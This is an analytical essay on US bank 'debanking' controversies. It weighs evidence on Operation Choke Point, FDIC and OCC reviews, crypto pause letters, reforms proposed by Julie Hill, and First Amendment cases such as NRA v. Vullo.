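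The U.S. Department of Justice's *Holding Accountable Financial Institutions that Knowingly Participate in Consumer Fraud* describes clear warnings to Four Oaks. Other banks sent it hundreds of notices that their customers had not authorized a debit. Four Oaks also knew that at least 13 of the processor's merchants had return rates of more than 30 percent on their debits, over 20 times the national average. One merchant's rate was above 70 percent.

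Four Oaks agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and forfeit another $200,000. It also accepted a permanent ban on serving processors with high-risk merchants unless it investigated and monitored them strictly. Lauren Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center called the case "a perfect example of what the Justice Department should be doing", as quoted in *United States Attorney Announces Settlement With Bank Accused Of Consumer Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of North Carolina.

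The critics point out that no court tested these allegations. Four Oaks Fincorp (2014), the bank's holding company, said that the bank admitted no facts and no liability. WRAL's *Four Oaks Bank agrees to $1M fine to settle DOJ suit* reports that Four Oaks officials told the judge they had become concerned about the agreement more than a year earlier, but that the processor would not release them. A small bank can seldom afford to fight the government in court. One industry lawyer told American Banker, in *Justice Department Turns Up Heat in Online Lending Probe*, that the department could "extract settlements from almost any bank they deal with". The settlement also left banking regulators to decide which merchants were high-risk, so their opinion of a trade became part of a court order.

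The critics could add that a high return rate is a less reliable sign of fraud among people who are short of money. Baker Donelson's *First Enforcement Action of Operation Choke Point* (2014) says that the vast majority of the transactions in the case were for internet payday lenders, and some of their borrowers' accounts would have been empty. This may explain part of the returns, but not the hundreds of notices about unauthorized debits, which are the best evidence against the bank.

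People also dispute how many of the lenders were lawful businesses. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Lending and the Integrity of the Banking System*, most online payday lenders do not obtain a license in every state where they lend. Among people who had borrowed from online payday lenders, 32 percent reported unauthorized withdrawals and 30 percent reported threats. Carl Packman, who has written a book on payday lending, argued in American Banker's *Why DOJ's 'Operation Choke Point' Is Necessary* that the operation was meant to stop banks from helping lenders reach borrowers in states that prohibit such loans. When a loan is legal where the lender has its office but illegal where the borrower lives, a bank that collects the payments is helping the lender evade the borrower's state law. That is a good reason to investigate unlicensed internet lenders, but it does not justify pressure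 on a lender with a license everywhere it lends.

Moreover, Four Oaks is a case about prosecutors. The Federal Reserve and the state supervised the bank, so the bank's conduct does not show how FDIC examiners behaved.

### The inspector general's audit of the FDIC

Defenders of the FDIC's conduct rely on the September 2015 audit by its Office of Inspector General. The auditors examined the agency's role in Operation Choke Point and how its examiners treated banks that served merchants on its high-risk list.

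The auditors called the FDIC's part in the operation "inconsequential". Two FDIC lawyers spent a combined total of about 50 hours on it from February to August 2013, much of that time on getting access to a Justice Department database. An FDIC executive then told them not to look at the contents. A department employee also gave the two lawyers a list of 15 banks that had received subpoenas, but the auditors found no evidence that it reached the regional offices or the examiners responsible for those banks. The department had chosen the banks without the FDIC's help. Its employees told the auditors they had not discussed with the FDIC whether to enclose the agency's guidance, which included examples of risky merchants, with the subpoenas.

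The auditors found no evidence that the FDIC had used the high-risk list to target banks. FDIC staff said they had meant it to illustrate which merchants the payments industry associated with fraud. To check this, the auditors compared the list's 30 categories with the policies of Visa, MasterCard, PayPal, Amazon, eBay and Google. For every category except coin dealers and government grants, at least one of the six companies treated the merchants as high-risk or refused to process their payments. Private companies had therefore reached similar judgments about firearms and tobacco, which weakens the charge that FDIC officials simply listed businesses they disliked.

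To see how examiners behaved, the auditors looked for banks that served merchants on the list or had dropped them, made payday or tax refund loans, had high return rates, or had received a subpoena. They found 130 among the 4,138 banks the FDIC supervised. They picked 25, covering every FDIC region, then discarded two that had no high-risk merchants as customers. For the remaining 23, they read examination reports, enforcement actions, correspondence and consumer complaints, and they interviewed executives at 19.

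Outside payday lending, the auditors found no case of the FDIC pressing one of these banks to refuse a merchant on the list. None of the executives reported pressure to drop a seller of guns, ammunition or tobacco. Executives at 18 of the 19 banks knew the article that contained the list. At 14 of those banks, they said it had not given them the impression that the FDIC discouraged such customers, and at the other four they said it had. The auditors concluded that the FDIC had acted within its broad legal authority but had not always followed its own written policy.

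Payday lending was a serious exception, and one case in Chicago supports both sides. In October 2012 an examiner noticed that a bank had an unusually large volume of returned debits, nearly all connected with one payday lender. Examiners visited the bank in December, found reasonable controls against fraud and recommended some improvements. This was ordinary supervision, but the regional office then set out to end the relationship anyway. An FDIC supervisor told the bank's managers that the main concern was its reputation, and cited the lender's "F" from the Better Business Bureau, a private organization that rates companies. The state regulator did not object to the customer, and a consultant hired by the bank found no significant risk, but in June 2013 the bank gave in. The supervisor wrote to a colleague that "from a legal perspective we don't have much of a position, if any."

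The sample cannot show how common such cases were, because the auditors chose the banks by judgment and, as they said themselves, the results cannot be projected onto the rest. Even if they had drawn the 23 banks at random and found no pressure, examiners could still have pressed roughly one in ten of the 130. The auditors looked where they had some reason to expect trouble, so the lack of cases involving gun or tobacco dealers is more reassuring than it would be in an ordinary sample. But because they searched for banks already known to deal with such merchants, they could easily have missed a bank that an examiner had talked out of accepting one.

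The audit's evidence had gaps besides the weak email search that Wainstein and his colleagues criticized. The auditors did not read all the emails they received, or any of the examiners' working papers. Four banks declined to be interviewed, and a former head of the FDIC's safety and soundness division did not answer repeated requests. The executives who did talk worked at banks the FDIC still supervised, and may have been careful about what they said. Even so, executives at three banks said the FDIC had pressed them to stop serving payment processors. A bank that drops a processor also cuts off every merchant that uses it, lawful or not, so these complaints cast some doubt on the audit's reassuring conclusion about merchants.

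The audit is good evidence that the FDIC did not run a campaign against every trade on its list. But the agency did not centrally track examiners' conversations with banks, so the audit is weak evidence that examiners rarely pressed banks that way.

### The Justice Department's review of its own lawyers

Members of Congress also asked the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates alleged misconduct by the department's lawyers, to examine the operation. According to JD Supra's summary of the office's July 2015 report, it reviewed thousands of pages of documents, including the subpoenas and the lawyers' emails, and took detailed written answers from the lawyers most involved. It found no professional misconduct. It agreed that the department appeared to have had specific evidence of fraud behind each subpoena, and found that relatively few subpoenas related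 to internet payday lending.

G. Bradley Weinsheimer, who wrote the letter reporting the review's findings, also answered the charge that the department had stretched the 1989 law on bank fraud. He said every court to consider the question had accepted the department's reading that the law can apply even if the bank lost no money. American Banker's *Choke Point Lawyers Treated Lenders Properly* quotes him saying that his office "did not find evidence of any effort to improperly pressure lawful businesses".

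Blaine Luetkemeyer, the Republican congressman who had led the request, told The Daily Signal that he did not "quibble with" the department's legal actions against banks that had done wrong. But he complained that the reviewers had ignored officials who discussed targeting lawful finance, and he described the result as close to a cover-up. The reviewers conceded that some memoranda seemed to disparage payday lending and that staff were "clearly pleased" by the operation's effect on the industry.

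The two positions are easier to reconcile than either side suggests, because a lawyer can have sound evidence for each subpoena and still be glad when other banks get scared. The reviewers asked whether the lawyers had committed misconduct and declined to judge whether the operation was worthwhile. They relied on the department's files and its lawyers' answers, which are reasonable evidence of what the lawyers intended but weak evidence of how worried bankers responded. Their conclusion that the operation did not compel banks to drop lawful customers therefore deserves less weight than their conclusion about the subpoenas, and it is also a government department's conclusion about its own staff.

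### The argument for caution over crypto

The defense of the FDIC's pause letters rests mainly on the crypto failures of 2022. In May, the stablecoin TerraUSD lost its fixed value, and it and a related token lost about $40 billion in market value within days. Celsius, a company that took crypto deposits and lent them out, froze withdrawals in June. Voyager Digital, a crypto broker, filed for bankruptcy in July. It had told customers that federal deposit insurance protected their money, and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve demanded that it stop. In November, FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, collapsed owing customers billions of dollars. A supervisor who had asked banks that spring to wait before entering this market could reasonably feel vindicated, and the worry that customers would misunderstand deposit insurance clearly had a basis in fact.

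Trouble in the crypto industry then spread to two banks. Silvergate, a California bank, took most of its deposits from crypto companies. After FTX collapsed, those customers needed cash at the same time and withdrew about $8 billion of their roughly $12 billion in deposits in the last three months of 2022. To pay them, Silvergate had to sell bonds at a heavy loss, because rising interest rates had reduced the bonds' value. In March 2023 it announced that it would close and repay its depositors.

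Signature Bank of New York was larger and more varied, and roughly a fifth of its deposits came from crypto companies. On Friday, March 10, 2023, the day Silicon Valley Bank failed, Signature's customers withdrew about 20 percent of its deposits. New York's Department of Financial Services closed Signature that Sunday.

Barney Frank, a former congressman who sat on Signature's board, said that regulators had closed the bank partly to send a message against crypto. The state regulator denied that crypto was a factor and said that the bank's managers had failed to provide reliable data about its condition. An FDIC review published that April blamed poor management and too much reliance on uninsured deposits. Both sides had reputations to protect, since Frank was a director of the failed bank and the FDIC had been one of its supervisors. But nobody disputes that Signature lost a fifth of its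 deposits that Friday, and a bank that loses that much in a day and cannot give its regulator dependable figures is in danger whatever business its customers are in. Critics also note that the buyer of Signature's business left behind about $4 billion of crypto-related deposits. The FDIC denied requiring this, and the buyer might well have chosen to avoid such deposits.

The prudential argument has better replies than Frank's. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were mostly technology companies and their investors, and they fled at least as fast, but regulators did not discourage banks from serving technology companies in response. An executive of Silvergate's parent company later told a bankruptcy court that the bank had stabilized and could have survived if regulators had not turned against banks with many crypto customers. The executive had an interest in making that claim, and it is difficult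 to test. The strongest reply is that the danger at Silvergate came from relying on one industry for most of its deposits. A supervisor can limit that industry's share and still leave room for a crypto company's payroll account. Caution also justified asking banks hard questions about the crypto products they wanted to offer, or refusing permission, but it did not justify taking months to respond to the banks' answers.

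### Why a bank may close an account unprompted

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to identify their customers, understand what transactions to expect from them and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. This is expensive when the customer is a payment processor, which may serve thousands of merchants and generally has no such duties of its own. Executives at seven of the 19 banks interviewed by the FDIC Office of Inspector General said the controls regulators recommended for processors were impractical, especially for small banks. Executives at one compared the monitoring to detective work.

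A bank that ignores fraud by a payment processor may pay heavily. Goodwin's *Regional Bank Settles Criminal and Civil Claims for $4.9 Million* (2015) reports that the Justice Department accused CommerceWest Bank of ignoring a processor's fraud and also charged it with a felony for failing to file suspicious activity reports. The $4.9 million settlement equaled more than 1 percent of the bank's assets, which Courthouse News put at roughly $422 million.

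Fraud also costs a bank money directly. If customers reclaim their payments after a merchant has disappeared, the bank that processed the debits may have to cover the refunds. The income meant to offset this risk can be tiny. Four Oaks earned less than nine cents on each debit it allowed, and its settlement cost more than all the fees it had received from the processor. A banker could decide from those figures, without a call from an examiner, that such customers were not worth keeping. The same calculation can count against an honest coin dealer or money transmitter, because the bank has to do about as much work to confirm that the business is honest.

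Secrecy makes an ordinary decision look suspicious. Federal law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, since a warned suspect could move the money or destroy evidence. The bank must also withhold anything that would reveal whether a report exists. If it reassured the customers it had not reported, the others could infer from its silence that they had been reported. Many banks therefore send the same vague letter to every customer whose account they close. Suppose a gun dealer's bank closes his account after reporting a series of odd cash deposits that had an innocent explanation. He receives a letter citing a business decision and reads in the news that regulators dislike gun dealers. He wrongly concludes that regulators were behind the closure, and the bank may not tell him the real reason.

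The critics accept that banks have these costs, but say that the costs depend on the regulators. The examiners who may dislike a customer also judge, in confidence, whether the bank monitors that customer adequately. In March 2014 a bank in the FDIC's Atlanta region asked a supervisor about processing payments for a Native American group that planned to offer payday loans online. He replied by email that the arrangement would receive close scrutiny and that "In-depth BSA and IT reviews of this relationship will also take place", meaning reviews of the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act and its information technology. He added that the bank's reputation could suffer even with proper controls. FDIC officials later said that the guidance he had cited did not apply. The regional director called the bank to correct him, but only six months later, after a search for documents that Congress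 had requested turned up the email.

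## The case that secret discretion is the fault, whoever holds office

A third group of critics objects mainly to the arrangement the Atlanta supervisor worked under, and less to his opinion of payday loans. Bank supervisors apply a vague standard, mostly in secret, to banks that have strong reasons to please them. Thousands of officials will hold this power under presidents of both parties, and sooner or later some of them will use it against a business or cause they dislike. Appointing better people helps only until someone else appoints their successors, so these critics want remedies that work no matter who governs.

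The complaints come from both political sides. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Shouldn't Regulate Reputation Risk at Banks*, the law professor Julie Andersen Hill lists churches, coal mines, firearms retailers, porn stars and condom companies among those who say regulators pressed banks to drop them. Complaints do not prove pressure, but investigators documented the FDIC's campaign against tax refund loans, which began under a Republican president and continued under a Democrat.

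### Hill's argument and her reforms

Hill, now dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, has made a detailed case for this view. She aims to explain why outsiders cannot find out how often regulators cause account closures, as the University of Houston Law Center reports in *University of Wyoming Law Dean Julie Hill Discusses Debanking and Financial Regulation* (2026). She does not claim to know how often it happens.

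In December 2025 Hill told a Senate subcommittee, in *Ensuring Fair Access to Banking*, that the persistent allegations were enough to justify reform, whether or not they were true. A bank cannot win customers' trust with a warranty, as a refrigerator maker can, because all its deposits are in danger if it fails. Depositors therefore trust banks partly because they trust the government supervisors who oversee those banks. If people come to think that supervisors act for political reasons, Hill argues, they may trust banks less and be quicker to withdraw their money.

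That last step is the weakest part of Hill's argument. Most depositors are insured and have little reason to care about an examiner's politics. She cites a book that blames the politicization of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former regulator of savings associations, for the failure in 2008 of the four largest institutions it supervised. The collapse of the mortgage market is at least as good an explanation. Her case for reform is stronger if it rests on fairness to customers.

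Her account of how supervisors get banks to comply is more persuasive. When examiners grade a bank's management, they consider how it has responded to their recommendations. Hill cites research suggesting that this grade makes up about half of the bank's overall rating. A financially healthy bank can therefore get a lower rating because its managers did not take advice, including advice about a customer. Banks seldom appeal. In 2024 they won one of the 17 final appeal decisions that the agencies published. The examiners may have been right in most of the other 16, but 17 is very few for a system with thousands of banks.

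Hill adds that secrecy hurts honest officials as well as customers, because a supervisor who had nothing to do with an account closure cannot clear himself. The agencies' regulations make supervisory information their property, so the agencies maintain that a banker who discloses it could be punished under a law against stealing government property. When Coinbase sought the crypto pause letters, the FDIC refused. After a court ordered it to produce them, it blacked out so much that the judge doubted its good faith.

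Some of Hill's reforms would reduce discretion. She wants Congress to abolish reputation risk as a separate ground for supervision, to change what the management grade measures, and to limit the penalties for a bank that declines a recommendation. She also wants banks to be able to appeal to a body that is outside the agencies' supervisory function and can review complaints thoroughly.

Other reforms would reduce secrecy. Congress would clarify that the criminal law does not protect all supervisory information as property, and decide how much confidentiality is necessary to prevent runs and keep banks candid. Agencies might then publish ratings or redacted examination reports, or regularly show confidential material to the members of Congress who oversee them. Hill also wants banks to explain their decisions about accounts, as Banking Dive reported in August 2025. In some money-laundering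 cases, she would let banks tell innocent customers the reason after a delay. She described a man who shared a name with a dead terrorist. He had told her students, "I just go from bank to bank." Each new bank closed his account within months.

The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, goes further and asks Congress to eliminate the confidentiality of these decisions. Hill is more cautious, but she argues that the release of the pause letters caused no runs, so agencies could disclose more. The letters were two or three years old when they came out and concerned plans for crypto products, so depositors learned little from them about whether a bank was solvent. The letters are therefore poor evidence for publishing ratings, but much better evidence for publishing what supervisors tell banks about lawful lines of business, the information that the debanking dispute lacks.

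Hill insists that only Congress can make such changes last, because the agencies gave similar assurances after Operation Choke Point and the dispute returned. She also told Banking Dive she worries that officials will find "new avenues for regulatory discretion" once Congress closes the old ones. If she is right, banning one pretext may achieve less than keeping a record of what supervisors say.

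### Why some scholars defend discretion

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), who once oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, explains why rules alone cannot keep banks safe. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, as an environmental regulator can measure a factory's emissions, so the rules use substitutes, such as a minimum amount of shareholders' capital to absorb losses. Tarullo points out that a bank can meet these requirements and still be in danger, because outsiders cannot see how carefully it made its loans and it can add new risks quickly. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic had mostly complied with the rules until shortly before they failed in the spring of 2023.

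Suppose a bank doubles its lending to office developers in a year without breaking any rule. An examiner who quietly persuades it to slow down may prevent a failure. By the time an agency has written a rule about office loans, the bank has already made the loans, and a public order might frighten depositors. This is the best argument for private correction, although private correction does not always work. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

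Persuasion also began as the gentler option. Under the National Banking Act of 1863, the Comptroller's main power over a bank that broke the law was to close it, which could deprive a town of credit. Examiners therefore used the threat of closure to bargain for better conduct. Congress did not give the agencies milder powers, such as issuing cease-and-desist orders, until 1966.

In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (2025), the historians Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta conclude that discretion distinguishes supervision from other kinds of government power, and they warn that supervision may lose its distinctive character without it. They describe supervision as a continuing negotiation over how much financial risk the government will bear and how much the banks will. They are replying to Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve vice chair, who said that supervision "sits uncomfortably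 with the responsibilities of government in a democracy" and wanted it to be more public and predictable. Tarullo gave his own answer in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* (2022), arguing that the usual legal tests for agency action fit supervision badly because they treat each act separately, whereas a supervisor and a bank have a continuing relationship.

Lev Menand, a law professor, defends supervision on narrower grounds. Banks create money when they lend, and he sees supervisors as guarding this privilege, which the government has granted to private firms. Menand (2023) argues that the government weakened this justification when it let other companies expand the money supply and let banks enter unrelated businesses. Conti-Brown and Vanatta object that no such settled bargain survived 160 years of political change. They are probably right about the history, but Menand's theory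 is more useful for preventing abuse because it suggests a limit. A supervisor who guards the money supply has no obvious reason to care whether a solvent bank serves a gun shop. If supervision is whatever each generation negotiates, it is harder to say when an official has gone too far.

Hill accepts that supervisors need discretion to judge financial risk, so she and the defenders of discretion disagree less than they first appear to. They would still have trouble telling a judgment about risk from dislike of an industry. Silvergate's dependence on crypto deposits was a real danger, but an examiner who disliked crypto could have raised the same objection. Tarullo found that supervisors failed at the three banks under leaders appointed by both parties, and he fears that senior officials' efforts to control examiners more closely may discourage the judgment that makes them useful. Reforms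 meant to stop examiners from bullying banks could also make them slow to confront a reckless one. That is a good reason to record and later disclose what examiners say about lawful customers, but to leave them freer when they discuss loans and deposits.

### When persuasion becomes unconstitutional

The First Amendment already forbids one form of the abuse these critics fear. Officials may criticize a speaker and urge others to shun him, but they may not try to silence him by threatening to punish others.

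*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) began when a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it thought unfit for young people. The commissioners could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but they reminded him that they could recommend prosecutions and told him that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about them. The distributor withdrew the books and later testified that he had wanted to avoid a court case. The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It noted that a distributor has little reason to sue over a few titles, so the publishers had to be able to. A bank pressed to drop one unpopular customer is in much the same position.

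In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court applied the rule to payments. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and MasterCard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for adult services. Both companies did so within days. Dart had no regulatory power over them, but he had written as a sheriff and hinted at legal trouble. The court ordered him to stop. Visa said it had not felt threatened, but Judge Richard Posner gave this little weight because a company's executives were unlikely to admit to being afraid.

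*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a financial regulator, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Her department was investigating insurance sold to members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which illegally covered them for intentional crimes. In February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to the NRA, she told them in private that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, and a press release with Governor Andrew Cuomo urging companies to cut their ties. Lloyd's did so within weeks.

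The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Vullo in 2022, partly because she had written the letters in an "even-handed, nonthreatening tone". In *Brief of Financial and Business Law Scholars as Amici Curiae*, Knight, Mocsary and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. They argued that banks and insurers feel bound by even mild guidance because regulators have so much power over them and use it with so little transparency.

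The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA in May 2024. It said courts should weigh together an official's words and tone, her regulatory authority over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether she referred to adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. The more direct an official's power, the less likely a company is to feel free to ignore her. Vullo could enforce insurance law against Lloyd's, but not "in order to punish or suppress" the NRA's speech. The justices had to assume that the NRA's account was true, so they decided only that the NRA had a plausible claim. Davis Polk's *Supervisory threats can violate First Amendment* points out that they did not decide whether supervisors may consider reputation risk at all.

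The NRA still lost when the case returned to the Second Circuit. On July 17, 2025, the court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established when they acted. The judges held that earlier cases had not clearly forbidden "regulatory action directed at the nonexpressive conduct of third parties", as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Selling insurance is not speech, and the judges saw only a "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against an insurer and silencing the NRA, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025).

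The NRA (2026) told the Supreme Court that the same reasoning would protect an anti-abortion governor who pressed insurers to drop an abortion-rights group. The Court declined to hear the case on February 23, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). The denial leaves the immunity ruling in place without endorsing it. An official who copied Vullo's alleged conduct today would have a weaker defense, because she would have had notice from the 2024 decision.

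### Why these cases help bank customers so little

All three cases concern speech. A payday lender or crypto company that loses its account because an examiner dislikes its products usually has no First Amendment claim. It has to argue that the agency ignored required procedures or denied it due process, as Advance America did, without winning a judgment.

A speaker whom federal supervisors target also has a harder time seeking damages. A federal civil rights statute lets people sue state officials such as Vullo for damages, but no such statute covers FDIC or Federal Reserve examiners. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let a man seek damages from a federal agent for First Amendment retaliation. The speaker can still ask a court to order the agency to stop.

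*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which the Supreme Court decided four weeks after *NRA v. Vullo*, makes such an order difficult to get. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The plaintiffs had thousands of pages of records, including emails in which officials berated the companies. The Court held, six to three, that they had no standing to seek an order. They needed to trace a particular restriction to a particular official and show that it was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun removing them before much of the pressure. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one plaintiff had shown enough, and warned that officials could escape review if they pressed companies subtly enough.

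Banks also have their own reasons to drop customers. Regulators' defenders emphasize the cost of monitoring a payment processor or a coin dealer, and that cost would help the government argue that the bank acted independently. The customer would also have to show that the bank would likely take him back if the pressure stopped.

The factors from *NRA v. Vullo* are equally hard to apply to a private conversation. The supervisor's authority over the bank is obvious, but a judge cannot assess the tone of a remark that nobody recorded, and an examiner who controls a bank's rating does not need to mention consequences. The bank knows whether it felt threatened, but it may be afraid to say so. American Banker's *Trump's executive order on debanking should trigger a reckoning* quotes Senator Bill Hagerty as saying that banks are "very concerned about regulatory retaliation".

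The publishers, Backpage and the NRA could all show a court what officials had written, and the Rhode Island distributor could testify about why he gave in. A bank president would need the agency's permission to volunteer the same kind of testimony about an examiner.

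## Who caused the account closures, regulators or banks?

Bankers can rarely testify about their examiners, so people who want to know why an account closed usually have to infer the reason from the closure itself. A gun dealer, for example, could get the same closure letter for any of several reasons. An examiner may have told the bank to drop him, or its managers may have guessed that an examiner soon would. The compliance department may have calculated that monitoring his cash deposits cost more than he paid in fees. Activists may have threatened a boycott, a city may have threatened to move its deposits, or the directors may simply dislike guns.

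Nicholas Anthony, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, divides debanking into four kinds. Officials bring about governmental debanking, while in operational debanking the bank has ordinary business reasons, and in political and religious debanking it objects to the customer's politics or faith. These categories are useful because people who complain about debanking often mean different things by it, but many cases fit more than one. For example, a bank may close an account because of the cost of monitoring it for money laundering, which is a business reason that regulators help create.

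The hardest closures to classify are those in which a bank drops a customer because it expects its examiner to criticize the account. The supervisor's power caused the closure, since the bank would otherwise have kept the customer. But no official did anything to that bank, and the examiner may have had no opinion about the customer. Punishing examiners would not prevent such closures, although limiting what they may criticize might.

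Several kinds of evidence could distinguish these causes. A written instruction would appear in the supervisor's files, as the FDIC's letters about tax refund loans did, but an investigator would also need the bank's files to find out whether the bank was only guessing at what its supervisor wanted. If supervisors caused the closures, banks should drop customers when their own agency changes its attitude, and similar banks under another agency should not. A bank that acted on its values should keep its restrictions after officials and activists lose interest. If the cost of monitoring was the reason, the bank should drop small customers and keep those that pay enough to cover it. This last pattern is weaker evidence because a bank under pressure from its regulator may also resist that pressure only for its best customers.

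### The loan records from Operation Choke Point

*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025, is the most careful attempt to measure the effect of official pressure. It uses timing and comparisons between banks to test whether those targeted in Operation Choke Point cut their lending to businesses on the FDIC's high-risk list.

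The economists used confidential records from the Federal Reserve, which collects them to test whether large banks could survive a crisis. The records cover corporate loan commitments above $1 million at banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They start in the second quarter of 2012, a few months before Justice Department lawyers proposed the operation, and the study uses them through the second quarter of 2016. The sample includes 5,670 firms in trades such as firearms, tobacco, dating services, pornography and online gambling. The economists left out categories that might be illegal, such as Ponzi schemes. They also left out payday lenders, few of which borrow from banks that large.

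Lending rises and falls for many reasons, so a fall at the targeted banks would prove little by itself. The economists used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at other banks from the change at the targeted banks over the same period. Here is an invented example with one bank of each kind.

| Credit promised to small gun dealers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted bank | $100 million | $94 million | −6% |
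| Comparison bank | $50 million | $52 million | +4% |

The estimated effect is −6 − 4 = −10 percentage points. This assumes that the targeted bank's lending would also have grown by 4 percent if nobody had investigated it. The assumption fails if the comparison bank grew only because it took on dealers that the targeted bank had dropped. In that case, neither bank's lending would have changed without the investigation, so the true cut is 6 percent and the method counts twice the lending that moved between the banks.

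The real calculation does this for thousands of loans at once, comparing firms of similar size in the same state and narrow industry. It also allows for lasting differences between banks and between firms.

The economists' preferred estimate is that targeted banks reduced the credit they promised to firms in the listed trades by about 4.6 percent relative to other banks. A simpler estimate gave 3.4 percent. Promised credit fell by about 9.5 percent for firms with less than $250 million in assets, with no measurable cut for large firms. The smaller firms' loans also came due about two months sooner, and banks asked them for collateral more often, but interest rate margins did not change.

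In a later draft, Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024) reported that targeted banks ended more of their relationships with the affected firms, most of which then borrowed from banks outside the operation. The average firm's total credit, loan terms, profits and investment did not change significantly. Large profitable firms even increased their credit, perhaps as insurance against losing another bank, while small firms with heavy debts ended up with modestly less.

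Critics of Operation Choke Point had relied mostly on inference to argue that it affected trades other than payday lending. The loan records give them some support by suggesting that lending to those trades did fall at targeted banks. The records are also better evidence on this than the inspector general's sample of 23 banks, because they cover far more loans and include a comparison group.

They are weaker evidence that the government caused the fall. The public version of the Justice Department's list of targeted banks is blacked out, so the economists relied mainly on a report by Charles Calomiris, an expert witness in the payday lenders' suit against the FDIC. He named banks and gave the first known dates on which they allegedly began cutting off high-risk customers. A bank therefore counts as targeted partly because it dropped customers. If a bank chose on its own to leave risky businesses,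 it might have dropped payday lenders and reduced its loans to gun dealers in the same year, and the study would attribute the reduced lending to the operation. This error is less likely because the economists checked the names against other documents and talked to former regulators.

They also argue that banks were targeted almost at random. Targeting was not clearly related to a bank's size, capital, liquidity, profits or share of lending to the listed trades, and lending at targeted and other banks had moved together before the operation. But none of those measures shows how well a bank controlled fraud, and the Justice Department said it had evidence of potential consumer fraud for every subpoena recipient. A bank that discovers it has been processing payments for fraudsters may well become stricter with all its riskier customers, even if no official has mentioned guns or tobacco.

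The finding that firms easily replaced their lenders is also less reassuring than it might seem, because Operation Choke Point mainly concerned payment processing and the study measures loans. The study has no data on checking accounts or on loans below $1 million, and most FDIC-supervised banks were no more than a fiftieth of the size needed to be included. A coin dealer who needs a deposit account may be less attractive to another bank than a company with a million-dollar credit line.

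Firms could also switch banks because the operation reached only some of them. Sachdeva and his colleagues say it is unclear what would have happened if regulators had targeted every bank. The joint warning about crypto that the three federal agencies issued in January 2023 came much closer to doing that, so a crypto company had fewer places to go. Firms can also struggle to replace their banks when no regulator is involved. The economists cite work by Green and Vallee, who found that coal companies could not fully replace their loans after banks chose to withdraw from coal.

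In 2016, Brian Baugh studied people who borrowed from payday lenders. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, he used data from a company that aggregates people's financial transactions to see how households' spending and borrowing changed after the operation restricted credit to online payday lenders. Such records help show whether the borrowers gained or lost, which matters a great deal for judging the policy, but they cannot show why a bank dropped a lender.

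### What the OCC found at nine large banks

A bank's internal documents are better evidence of its motives than its lending figures, and the OCC has collected many such documents. In 2025, on President Trump's orders, the OCC began reviewing the nine largest national banks it supervises, from JPMorgan Chase to BMO Bank.

The OCC (2025) published preliminary findings that December. Between 2020 and 2023, it said, the banks had restricted their dealings with nine kinds of customer:

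- oil and gas projects in the Arctic
- coal mines and coal-fired power plants
- makers and sellers of firearms
- private prisons
- payday lenders, debt collectors and repossession agencies
- tobacco and e-cigarette companies
- adult entertainment
- political action committees and parties
- digital asset businesses

The banks' reasons differed by industry. The limits on Arctic drilling were generally part of climate campaigns, and the banks had described such environmental policies in their own public reports. This suggests that the limits came from executives' convictions, or a wish to please investors and activists, more than from pressure by examiners. One bank restricted activities that it admitted were legal but considered "contrary to [the bank's] values". At least two banks mentioned polarized public opinion in explaining their firearms policies. Banks often attributed their limits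 on digital assets to concern about financial crime, which could mean a real risk of money laundering, the cost of checking for it, or fear of what examiners would say.

The OCC used the word "restrictions" broadly, to cover both outright refusals and rules that required a senior manager to review a customer before the bank accepted it. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the preliminary report a "nothing burger" for this reason, according to Banking Dive. He said the OCC had found heightened review but no evidence that banks had denied anyone service, and that everything the banks did was legal. The preliminary report did not identify any customer whom a bank had turned away, but Levitin understated what the policies said. Some banks had declared that they would not serve companies that earned more than a certain share of their revenue from coal, and a coal company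 that read such a policy would have had little reason to apply.

By the time it published its final report on October 14, 2026, the OCC had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints, about 420,000 pages of bank documents and hundreds of individual decisions, according to the National Law Review. Its examiners tested how banks had decided to accept customers, expand their services, or restrict or close their accounts between 2020 and September 2025. The OCC concluded that vague policies on reputation risk had disadvantaged some customers because of their views or their lawful business. It did not find that any bank had broken the law.

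The final report named six restricted industries and no longer included payday lending, although the OCC said the list was incomplete. The omission is unfortunate because investigators have better evidence of pressure by regulators for payday lending than for any other industry. Comparing banks' stated reasons for avoiding payday lenders with what examiners are known to have done would have helped to show how often the two match.

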